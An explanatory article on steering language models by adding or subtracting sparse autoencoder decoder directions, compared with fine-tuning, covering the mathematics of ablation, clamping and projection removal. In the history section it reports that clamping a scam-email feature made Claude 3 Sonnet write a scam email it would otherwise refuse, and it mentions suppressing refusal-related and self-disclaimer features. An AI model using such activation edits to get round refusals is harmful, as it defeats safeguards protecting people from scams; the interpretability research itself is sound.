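# Steering a Model with Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Directions, Compared with Fine-Tuning

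## What are decoder directions, activation steering and fine-tuning?

Activation steering and fine-tuning are two ways of changing what a trained neural network produces. Fine-tuning trains the network further on new examples, which changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each input. A common way to steer is to add or subtract a vector that represents a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first, provides many such vectors, called decoder directions. Most of the experiments relevant to comparing the two methods used open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and some used image generators.

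### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the string and runs the transformer again, repeating this until it picks an end-of-text token.

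The network begins by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer moves information between token positions, and the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added:

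$$x^{(\ell)} = e + \sum_{k<\ell} o_k$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $o_k$ is the output of layer $k$. After the last block, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities.

An activation reflects only a token and the text before it, because attention has no access to later tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the network cannot yet distinguish the two kinds of bar.

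Steering is simple to carry out because the residual stream is additive. Researchers add a vector to the stream in the same way that a layer adds its output, and Elhage and colleagues point out that added information stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They also observe that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something in particular, so they look for meaningful directions instead.

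### The linear representation hypothesis

This search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version in which an activation is a sum, $h = \sum_i c_i$, with one vector $c_i$ for each concept present. If that is right, adding or subtracting a concept's vector adds or removes the concept without changing the other terms of the sum. The idea has some plausibility because transformers consist largely of linear maps, and experimenters have found many directions that affect the output as expected. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that the strong claim, that all features are linear, universal and disentangled, is almost certainly false for transformer language models,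 while accepting that some features are close to linear over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the hypothesis as usually worded is falsifiable, since a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specific model, location, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. Steering requires only that the concept being steered is approximately linear at the layer where the researcher intervenes.

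### Sparse autoencoders

The hypothesis does not specify the directions, and finding them is hard because a model seems to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere with one another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that happened to occur alongside the target concept.

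An SAE attempts to recover the separate directions from a large sample of activations, without labels. It has two layers. For an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers, the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one for each feature in the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present on this token. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder direction, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is its decoder direction. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU or JumpReLU. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU has a learned positive threshold for each feature, replaces values below it with zero and leaves larger values unchanged.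 With either function, a feature's activation is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present, but never negative.

Training minimises a loss with two parts, an error term and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, used an L1 penalty, $S = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$. Including the length of the decoder direction prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. A known defect of L1 is that it also reduces the values of features that should be active. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a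 public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, combined JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, which counts the active features. This count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so *Gemma Scope* used an approximate gradient to train the thresholds. The language model stays frozen throughout, though training a full set of SAEs for it takes a lot of compute.

The dictionary is much larger than the activation ($M \gg n$) because of superposition. A dictionary with only $n$ entries would have to merge concepts that the model represents separately. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* have about 16,000 to 1 million features, for residual streams of a few thousand dimensions.

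With more vectors than dimensions, infinitely many combinations can rebuild the same activation perfectly, so training needs a criterion besides accuracy to choose between them. The sparsity penalty favours combinations of few features, because any given piece of text probably involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, the largest of which had about 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. These explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Roughly 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of usable concepts in it.

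Training produces features without labels, so people or language models read the passages on which each feature is most active and write a label for it. Some papers, including Lieberum et al., call the learned features "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model may represent.

### Why steering uses the decoder direction

Each feature has two vectors: an encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the activation when it is present. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that a vector that is good for detecting something doesn't have to represent it cleanly, because the vector must also cancel out whatever else tends to be present.

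A two-dimensional example shows the difference between steering with a decoder direction and steering with an encoder direction. Suppose two features have the overlapping decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. To measure the first feature without interference from the second, the encoder direction must be perpendicular to $d_2$, as $(1, -0.75)$ is. Adding $d_1$ raises the first feature by one unit and leaves the second unchanged. Adding $(1, -0.75)$ raises the first feature by about 1.56 units but also lowers the second by about 0.94, an unwanted side effect. Real SAEs fit their data only approximately, but the same reason for preferring the decoder direction applies.

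Steering with an SAE then comes down to one line:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The rest of the network runs on $x'$ instead of $x$. A positive steering strength $\alpha$ strengthens a concept, and a negative one suppresses it. To suppress a concept, researchers may subtract a fixed amount, subtract what the feature currently contributes (feature ablation), or hold the feature at a chosen value (clamping).

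### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from examples of the behaviour that a developer wants. In its plainest form each example is a prompt $p$ with a desired response $y$, and the loss is the same next-token loss that the model had in its original training, computed on the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the desired response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. At each step, the training software runs the model on a batch of examples, works backwards through the network to compute how the loss depends on each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights.

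LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the data and the loss but trains much less. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. For a square $W$ with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million in $W$.

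With either kind of fine-tuning, the developer specifies the desired behaviour, and gradient descent determines which weights change. A developer who steers with an SAE starts with an internal variable that seems to represent the relevant concept, and must test how changing it affects the output.

### Where the method came from

By 2016, researchers were shifting activations in image generators along a "smile" direction. The version that became popular for language models dates from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. This required no training. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters)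 raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Later work often averages over many pairs of prompts to reduce noise. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) used 340 pairs to build one such difference-in-means vector, for a model's willingness to accept correction.

Vectors of this kind need a new set of examples for every concept. A single SAE training run yields millions of candidate directions, including some for concepts that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues showed in May 2024 that steering with these directions could work on a large commercial model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then clamped individual features, which means holding them at chosen values. The model produced an error message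 for a correct program when a feature for errors in code was clamped to a high value. Clamping a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum made the model write a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write, and clamping a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum made it describe itself as the bridge.

Anthropic put a version of that last experiment online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the steered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the post introducing the demonstration, Anthropic stressed that it had used neither a hidden instruction nor fine-tuning, and called the change "precise" and "surgical".

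The demonstration made SAE steering famous, but it is weak evidence about how well the method works. Templeton and colleagues were testing whether features have the effects their labels suggest, and they had not rigorously compared features with other ways of steering. In a few case studies, they built difference vectors from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out a feature, and most of those vectors failed to steer the model even where the feature succeeded. They did not compare steering with fine-tuning. Claude 3 Sonnet is also a closed model, so outsiders could not repeat the work. Open collections such as *Gemma Scope* made systematic comparison practical. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended that collection to Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

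A developer might use either approach to stop a model from talking about weddings. With an SAE, the developer would find a feature that is active on text about weddings and subtract its decoder direction from the residual stream at each token while the model runs. With fine-tuning, the developer would collect prompts that invite talk of weddings, pair each with a response that avoids the subject, and train the model's weights or a LoRA adapter until the model gave such responses by itself.

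## What happens inside the model when a decoder direction is subtracted?

There are several ways to subtract a wedding feature's decoder direction $d_i$ from the residual stream, all of the form

$$x' = x - s(x)\,d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation at one token and $s(x)$ is the amount to remove. They differ in how they set that amount, and the difference matters most on text that has nothing to do with weddings.

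### Four ways to set the amount

Fixed subtraction removes the same amount $\alpha$ from every token:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,d_i$$

The developer needs the SAE only to find $d_i$, so the encoder does not have to run while the model generates text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, scaled each decoder direction to length one and added a positive or negative multiple of it at every token of the prompt and the reply.

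Feature ablation removes exactly what the feature contributes, so the encoder has to measure the feature on each token:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

A milder variant multiplies the feature's value by a factor instead of setting it to zero. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which applied SAEs to models that control robots, used one adjustable factor for all such edits. A factor of zero ablates the feature, one half halves its contribution, and anything above one amplifies it.

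Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value $c$ on every token:

$$x' = x - \big(f_i(x) - c\big)\,d_i$$

Setting $c = 0$ ablates the feature, and a negative $c$ subtracts more than the feature contributed. Templeton and colleagues clamped their feature for errors in code to minus five times its usual maximum and gave Claude 3 Sonnet a Python session with a misspelled variable name. The model then predicted the output of a correct program instead of the error message it had produced without clamping. When they added another Python input marker to the end of the prompt, the clamped model rewrote the function without the mistake, although this result was sensitive to details of the prompt.

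Projection removal, also called directional ablation, ignores the encoder and removes everything in the activation that lies along $d_i$:

$$x' = x - \frac{d_i^\top x}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\,d_i$$

Removing an activation's component along $d_i$ leaves a vector perpendicular to $d_i$. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough* that this also amounts to adding a multiple of a direction, where the multiple depends on the activation.

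### Why the reconstruction error goes back in

Ablation and clamping change one of the SAE's feature values, but the rest of the network runs on activations, so the edit has to be converted back into one. Decoding the full edited list would do this, but it would also replace $x$ with an imperfect reconstruction on every token, even where the feature was absent and the edit changed nothing. An experimenter then couldn't separate the effect of removing the wedding feature from the effect of reconstruction error.

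Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this in three steps, following Templeton and colleagues. They compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, set feature $i$ to $c$, and decode the edited values and add $e$ to the result:

$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\,d_j + c\,d_i + e = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

The bias and all the other features cancel, which leaves the formula for clamping. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of an image model, gets the same result by decoding twice, once from the original feature values and once from the edited ones, and adding the difference to the original activation. Practice was less settled in 2024, when *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* described the error term as an optional correction.

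Restoring the error $e$ can preserve part of a concept that the edit is meant to suppress. If the SAE captures only part of how the model represents weddings, the rest remains in $e$, so the activation can still represent weddings even when the wedding feature's value is zero.

### A worked example

Take the overlapping directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier example, and let them stand for weddings and parties. Suppose the encoder reads both features exactly. A token with 3 units of weddings and 2 units of parties has the activation

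$$x = 3\,d_1 + 2\,d_2 = (4.2,\ 1.6)$$

and a token with 2 units of parties and no weddings has $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. The table gives the result of each operation on both tokens.

| Operation | Amount removed | Weddings and parties, (4.2, 1.6) | Parties only, (1.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | $f_1(x)$ | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Projection removal | $d_1^\top x$ | (0, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) |
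| Clamping to −2 | $f_1(x) + 2$ | (−0.8, 1.6) | (−0.8, 1.6) |
| Fixed subtraction, $\alpha = 5$ | 5 | (−0.8, 1.6) | (−3.8, 1.6) |

Feature ablation is ideal here because it makes the wedding token exactly what it would have been without the wedding concept and leaves the other token unchanged. This assumes an exact encoder, since ablation removes nothing when the encoder misses the concept. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that matches its label, so developers often cannot check this assumption.

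Projection removal also weakens the party feature. The wedding token's first coordinate is 4.2, of which 3 comes from the wedding feature and 1.2 from the party feature, and projection removal deletes both. The dot product of the activation with $d_2$ is 2 after ablation but 1.28 after projection removal. The party token loses the same amount, although it had no wedding component to remove. How much this matters depends on the rest of the network. A later layer that measured the party feature by taking the dot product with $(0, 1.25)$, which is perpendicular to $d_1$, would still get 2.

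Clamping to −2 and subtracting $5\,d_1$ have the same effect on the wedding token but very different effects on the party token. Subtraction moves every activation by the same vector, so the two tokens remain 3 units apart and the party token ends up far below zero. Clamping gives both tokens the same value, which erases the information about which one involved weddings. Both operations also change activations on text that does not contain the concept.

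Conditional clamping avoids this by editing a token only if the feature is active on it. In the example, it would give (−0.8, 1.6) for the wedding token and leave the party token unchanged. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues used it to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Gemma 2 2B (*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, 2025). They set the chosen features to a large negative value wherever the features exceeded a small threshold. In another version, they used the biology features only to decide when to edit, and changed a single other feature labeled as refusal.

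Clamping to a positive value can push different tokens in opposite directions. If $c = 1$, a token whose weddings feature is at 3 loses 2 units, and a token whose feature is at 0 gains 1. For this reason, Duan (2026) added a fixed amount instead in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Clamping to zero or a negative value avoids the problem, because feature values are never negative and so clamping can't raise them. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tested a version of clamping for strengthening a concept that raises a feature to the target but never lowers it. This change made no significant difference to how well steering worked.

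### From the edited layer to the next token

The subtraction carries through to the end of the network unless a later layer happens to cancel it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, wrote the final token scores of a steered model in a form that separates this direct route from everything else. With the sign changed for subtraction, it is

$$y = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(x - \alpha\,d_i + R(\alpha)\big)$$

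where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector just before it. The term $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of what the later layers add. It depends on $\alpha$ because those layers compute their outputs from the edited activation.

Ignoring normalisation, the direct route changes the score of token $t$ by $-\alpha\,w_t^\top d_i$, where $w_t$ is that token's row of $W_U$. Subtracting a wedding direction lowers the score of "bride" if the row for "bride" points roughly along $d_i$. It also raises the score of every token whose row points the opposite way, regardless of the token's meaning.

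The indirect route runs through the later layers. An MLP that normally responds to the wedding direction by adding related vocabulary to the stream will add less of it, and any component that takes its input from an overlapping direction will change its output as well. Duan describes both routes with a first-order approximation. Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the value of some feature $j$ at a later layer, as a function of the activation $x$ at the edited layer. For a fixed subtraction,

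$$\Delta \phi_j \approx -\alpha\,\nabla \phi_j(x)^\top d_i, \qquad \Delta y \approx -\alpha\,J_y(x)\,d_i$$

The gradient $\nabla \phi_j(x)$ measures how sensitive the later feature is to each coordinate of $x$, and the Jacobian $J_y(x)$ does the same for all the token scores. If the approximation holds, the later feature changes in proportion to the steering strength and to the dot product of $d_i$ and $\nabla \phi_j(x)$. Doubling the strength then doubles every effect, and subtracting two directions has the sum of their separate effects.

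Duan calls these approximations "motivational only" and used them to decide which statistics might predict the effects of steering. For 300 features in each of four models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, Duan added the decoder direction with a strength of 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Statistics computed beforehand, such as how crowded a direction's neighbourhood is and how directly it affects the token scores, predicted the downstream changes better than the frequency or size of the feature's activations did. The relationship was weak in Gemma 2 2B, and the most useful statistic varied by model. These results modestly support the local picture at a small steering strength.

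### Where the first-order account fails

The approximation treats the network as linear around $x$, but networks contain many nonlinearities. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate of the activation. On the wedding token, its output is 3.2. The approximation predicts that subtracting $5\,d_1$ will lower this to −1.8, but the output stops at 0, and further subtraction has no effect.

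Suppose another unit computes $\max(0, -x_1)$. Its output and gradient are 0 on both tokens, so the approximation predicts no change. But after fixed subtraction, the unit outputs 0.8 on the wedding token and 3.8 on the party token, whereas feature ablation would have left it at 0 on both. Subtracting more than a feature contributed can therefore activate units that were inactive on the original text.

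Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the effect of subtracting several directions together is not always the sum of their separate effects. In Qwen3-1.7B, they chose three features with nearly perpendicular directions, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they subtracted any one of them at a strength of 500, the model still wrote an intact recipe for tomato soup and intact instructions for changing a tyre. When they subtracted all three at that strength, the model produced the outline of such texts with placeholder words instead of content.

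The combined vector was longer than any of its parts, which could have explained the result, so the experimenters compared it with random directions that distorted the activation by the same amount. A strict detector flagged placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies with the three features subtracted and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Subtracting a single feature at double strength caused a similar distortion but did not produce the same kind of output. The damage therefore depended on both the combination of directions and the size of the change.

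Normalisation is another source of nonlinearity. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention layer and MLP, and again before the unembedding. In the worked example, the wedding token's activation has a length of about 4.49, and dividing by that length gives a second coordinate of 0.36. Ablation leaves the original second coordinate unchanged but shortens the activation to a length of 2, so the rescaled coordinate rises to 0.8. Fixed subtraction lengthens the party token's activation, so its rescaled second coordinate falls from 0.8 to 0.39.

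A single feature usually accounts for a much smaller share of the activation's length in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions. But steering strengths can be large compared with that length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average length of about 1,577 for prompt tokens and about 840 for reply tokens in Qwen3-1.7B, and they tried strengths of up to 1,000. Subtracting the same fixed amount therefore changes the reply activations proportionally more than the prompt activations.

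Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what happens as the strength keeps growing. Because every later layer normalises its input, $R(\alpha)$ stays within a fixed bound while $\alpha\,d_i$ does not. With steering at every position, the scores then approach

$$y \to W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(-d_i)$$

which no longer depends on the prompt. Extreme subtraction does not produce ordinary text with weddings left out. It favours whichever tokens have rows that point most directly away from the wedding direction.

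A simplified model of a transformer predicts that, at moderate strengths, most tokens related to the target concept first become more probable and then less probable as the strength increases, while a few keep becoming more probable until they dominate. It also predicts that the average loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength near zero. Both patterns appeared in tests on eleven language models. This work used difference-in-means vectors, which are computed from averages over contrasting examples, rather than decoder directions. The limit at extreme strength holds for any direction because it follows from the architecture, but the other two predictions assume a difference-in-means vector.

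### Earlier tokens and generated text

An edit at one token also affects the tokens after it, through attention. At each position, an attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the normalised activation. The weight that a later token gives to an earlier token $t$ is proportional to $\exp(q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. If normalisation is left out, subtracting $\alpha\,d_i$ from token $t$ changes its key and value in every head of the next layer to

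$$k_t' = k_t - \alpha\,W_K d_i, \qquad v_t' = v_t - \alpha\,W_V d_i$$

where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's key and value matrices. The edit therefore changes both how much attention the token receives and what it passes on. The effect on attention is exponential. If the edit lowers $q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d_k}$ by 2, the token's weight before rescaling falls to about 14 per cent of what it was.

Steering one token can have much the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu proved that, if the rest of the context is fixed and an attention head's matrices meet a mild condition, some change to a single token's activation gives exactly the output the head would have had at a later token if the prompt had contained an extra token. The required vector depends on the context, and the match gets worse as the later token's own activation changes.

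Subtracting a direction from every token disturbs attention more widely than subtracting it from the prompt alone. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compared attention weights in Gemma 2 2B under vectors trained to steer only the prompt and vectors trained to steer the whole sequence. Steering the whole sequence sharply reduced tokens' attention to themselves and to the words of the instruction, while steering only the prompt changed much less.

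Software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, so traces of an edit remain after a developer switches it off. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It steered the middle layers while the software filled the cache for a first message and a prewritten reply, then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The model could still detect the injection, and because the prewritten reply contained no clue, the cache was its only source of information about it.

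An edit also carries forward through the generated text, which affects every layer, including those below the edit. If the first sentence of a reply avoids weddings, the rest is less likely to mention them. The wedding feature should then be less active, so feature ablation removes less and less, while fixed subtraction continues at full strength. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that changes accumulate across layers and tokens, and that small edits can compound into "oversteering". It proposes modifying the cache only once, after the model has processed the prompt.

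Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens from that point on, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. This held in models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, even when the task was to format a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. For the additive version of steering, they used difference-in-means vectors. Their experiments don't show whether the effect persists through the altered keys and values or through the words the model has already written.

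Generated text can also counteract steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes replies in which a model under SAE-derived steering stopped, said it would start over and returned to the question. Ablating a set of features associated with this behaviour reduced explicit restarts by 25 per cent. The features had mixed effects, and the paper does not identify them as a dedicated monitoring circuit.

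### What a value below zero means

Fixed subtraction and negative clamping can both give a feature a value below zero, which never happens in SAE training. The decoder learns to rebuild activations only from positive amounts of its directions. Training gives $3\,d_1$ a role because activations with about that much of the feature occur in the data, but nothing in the training loss determines what $-2\,d_1$ should represent. It might represent the opposite of weddings, some unrelated concept or nothing that the model uses.

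In 2024, Mayne and colleagues studied a related problem with using an SAE to interpret a steering vector. They computed a difference-in-means vector for willingness to accept correction at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the features active on either set of contrasting prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative set. An accurate decomposition of the vector would give all of these features negative coefficients, but an SAE can only give them zero.

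An SAE can also represent a negative amount of one feature as a positive amount of another. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, and the SAE's decomposition of the vector included feature 3517, even though that feature was rarely active on either set of prompts. This suggests that if a developer subtracts more of feature 14004 than is present, the effect in the SAE's decomposition, and perhaps in later layers, would resemble adding feature 3517.

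Mayne and colleagues also found that the encoder's bias dominated these readings, because the steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation. When they gave the SAE a vector of zeros, its strongest feature had a value of 89.06, compared with 95.04 for the same feature on the steering vector. Lengthening the vector did not solve the problem, because subtracting one set of activations from another removes components shared by all normal activations. They proposed running the SAE on the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the feature values, which allows negative values.

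In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla later examined 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. When a steering vector was decomposed into SAE features, the feature that matched the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Shukla treats this as a test of whether steering vectors represent the concepts they produce. The earlier results suggest another possible explanation, that SAEs describe such vectors poorly even when the vectors do carry the concept.

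Large negative values can change behaviour, as in the Python session, but a feature's label doesn't reliably predict the change. When Khoriaty and colleagues set a refusal feature to −500 on tokens about dangerous biology, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell almost to the level of guessing, although one might have expected the model to answer more readily.

### One direction at different strengths

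Even positive amounts of the same direction can have different meanings. In the November 2026 note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt trained one vector that steers a language model towards four tasks, with only one task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

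The results contradict the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Gradient descent searched specifically for vectors that violate these assumptions, so the experiments show that a network can respond to a direction this way, but not how often an SAE's decoder directions behave like that. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

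Hewitt anticipates the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural, but sees no reason to regard SAE directions as more natural. One relevant difference is that SAE training selects directions that help reconstruct activations from real text, at the strengths at which they occur there, whereas Hewitt's vectors need not occur in any activation. This gives some reason to trust a decoder direction within its feature's normal range, but not at negative values or several times the normal maximum, where much steering happens.

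Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested actual decoder directions and found similar switches. In Gemma 2 2B, they subtracted the direction of a feature labelled as AI self-disclaimers, which are statements that the model is only an AI. At a strength of 200, the model stopped making disclaimers and instead wrote fluently as a collective "we". In Qwen3-1.7B, they produced the switch by adding the direction of a feature with the same label. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of replies contained disclaimers. At a strength of 500, the model wrote as a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. At 1,000, no replies contained disclaimers.

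Other features behaved differently. One in Qwen3-1.7B changed the output steadily in a single direction as the strength increased, and another seemed to switch but only produced broken text. A search of the 50 top-ranked features in that model found no other coherent switch. But the model's text had already begun to degenerate at the strengths where its style changed, so the search provides little evidence about how common such switches are.

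## Why does this need no gradients, and how does it differ from changing the weights?

Suppose a developer has an SAE and has already settled on a wedding feature, a layer and a strength. The model then processes each token in four steps:

1. The network runs as usual up to the chosen layer and produces the activation $x$.
2. The software looks up $d_i$ in the decoder matrix and multiplies it by $-\alpha$.
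3. It adds the result to $x$.
4. The remaining layers run on the new activation and produce the token scores.

Steering differs from ordinary use only in steps 2 and 3, which are a lookup and an addition. Fine-tuning needs gradients because it adjusts the weights to fit target responses. Steering has no target responses and updates no weights, so it needs no backward pass. Feature ablation also takes a dot product with the encoder direction and applies a threshold, but both are forward computations.

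Gradient descent trained both the language model and the SAE that produced $d_i$. Some methods of choosing a feature also use gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects a given output, although a developer can instead read labels or compare activations on two sets of text. "Training-free" therefore describes the use of an existing SAE. If nobody has trained one for the chosen model and layer, the developer has to do so first, which takes considerable compute.

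### Fixed subtraction as a change of bias

Steering leaves the weights alone, but one version of it has an exact counterpart among weight changes. The last linear layer of a transformer block multiplies the MLP's hidden values $z$ by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and adds a bias $b$, a constant vector. If $u$ is the residual stream just before the MLP's output joins it, the block's output is $x = u + W_{\text{out}}z + b$. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the decoder direction gives

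$$x' = u + W_{\text{out}}\,z + b - \alpha\,d_i = u + W_{\text{out}}\,z + (b - \alpha\,d_i)$$

A model with the bias $b - \alpha\,d_i$ computes the same output as the steered model, without any steering code. Many recent models have no bias in this layer, so the developer adds one equal to $-\alpha\,d_i$. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat steering as a special case of updating a model's parameters.

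Steering is equivalent to changing a bias only under three conditions. It must apply at every position, as a bias does, which excludes steering only the prompt or only the last token. It must add a constant vector, which excludes ablation and clamping because the size of their change depends on the activation. The linear layer's output must also be added directly to the residual stream.

Gemma models, which supply much of the evidence on SAE steering, do not meet the last condition. Gemma 2 normalises the output of its attention layer before adding it to the stream (*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, 2025). *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar step after the MLP in Gemma 3. The vector's size before normalisation varies from token to token, so a change to the bias reaches the stream in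 varying amounts and also rescales the rest of the MLP's output. A developer can restore the equivalence by adding a new bias after the normalisation.

Training a bias and training a steering vector may produce different vectors, even where the forward computation is the same. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that researchers usually train the bias inside the block and the steering vector in the residual stream, so the two can receive different gradients. This doesn't affect a decoder direction, which the developer uses without further training.

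Projection removal has an exact counterpart too, although the amount it removes depends on the activation. If $d$ has length one, then

$$W_{\text{out}}\,z - d\,(d^\top W_{\text{out}}\,z) = (W_{\text{out}} - d\,d^\top W_{\text{out}})\,z$$

so a developer can build the removal into the matrix, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains. To match removal at every layer, the developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with the embeddings and any biases. Gemma's extra normalisation interferes here as well.

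### Ablation as one extra neuron

Feature ablation cannot become a bias, but it has the form of a very small MLP. Let $w_i$ be the feature's encoder direction and $\beta_i$ its encoder bias. With a ReLU feature, ablation computes

$$x' = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x + \beta_i)\,d_i$$

A simple MLP neuron takes the dot product of its input with one vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a second vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Ablation works like one such neuron, with the encoder direction as its first vector and minus the decoder direction as its second. An ordinary neuron's second vector lies in the same space as a steering vector, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) relies on this to turn steering vectors into weight edits.

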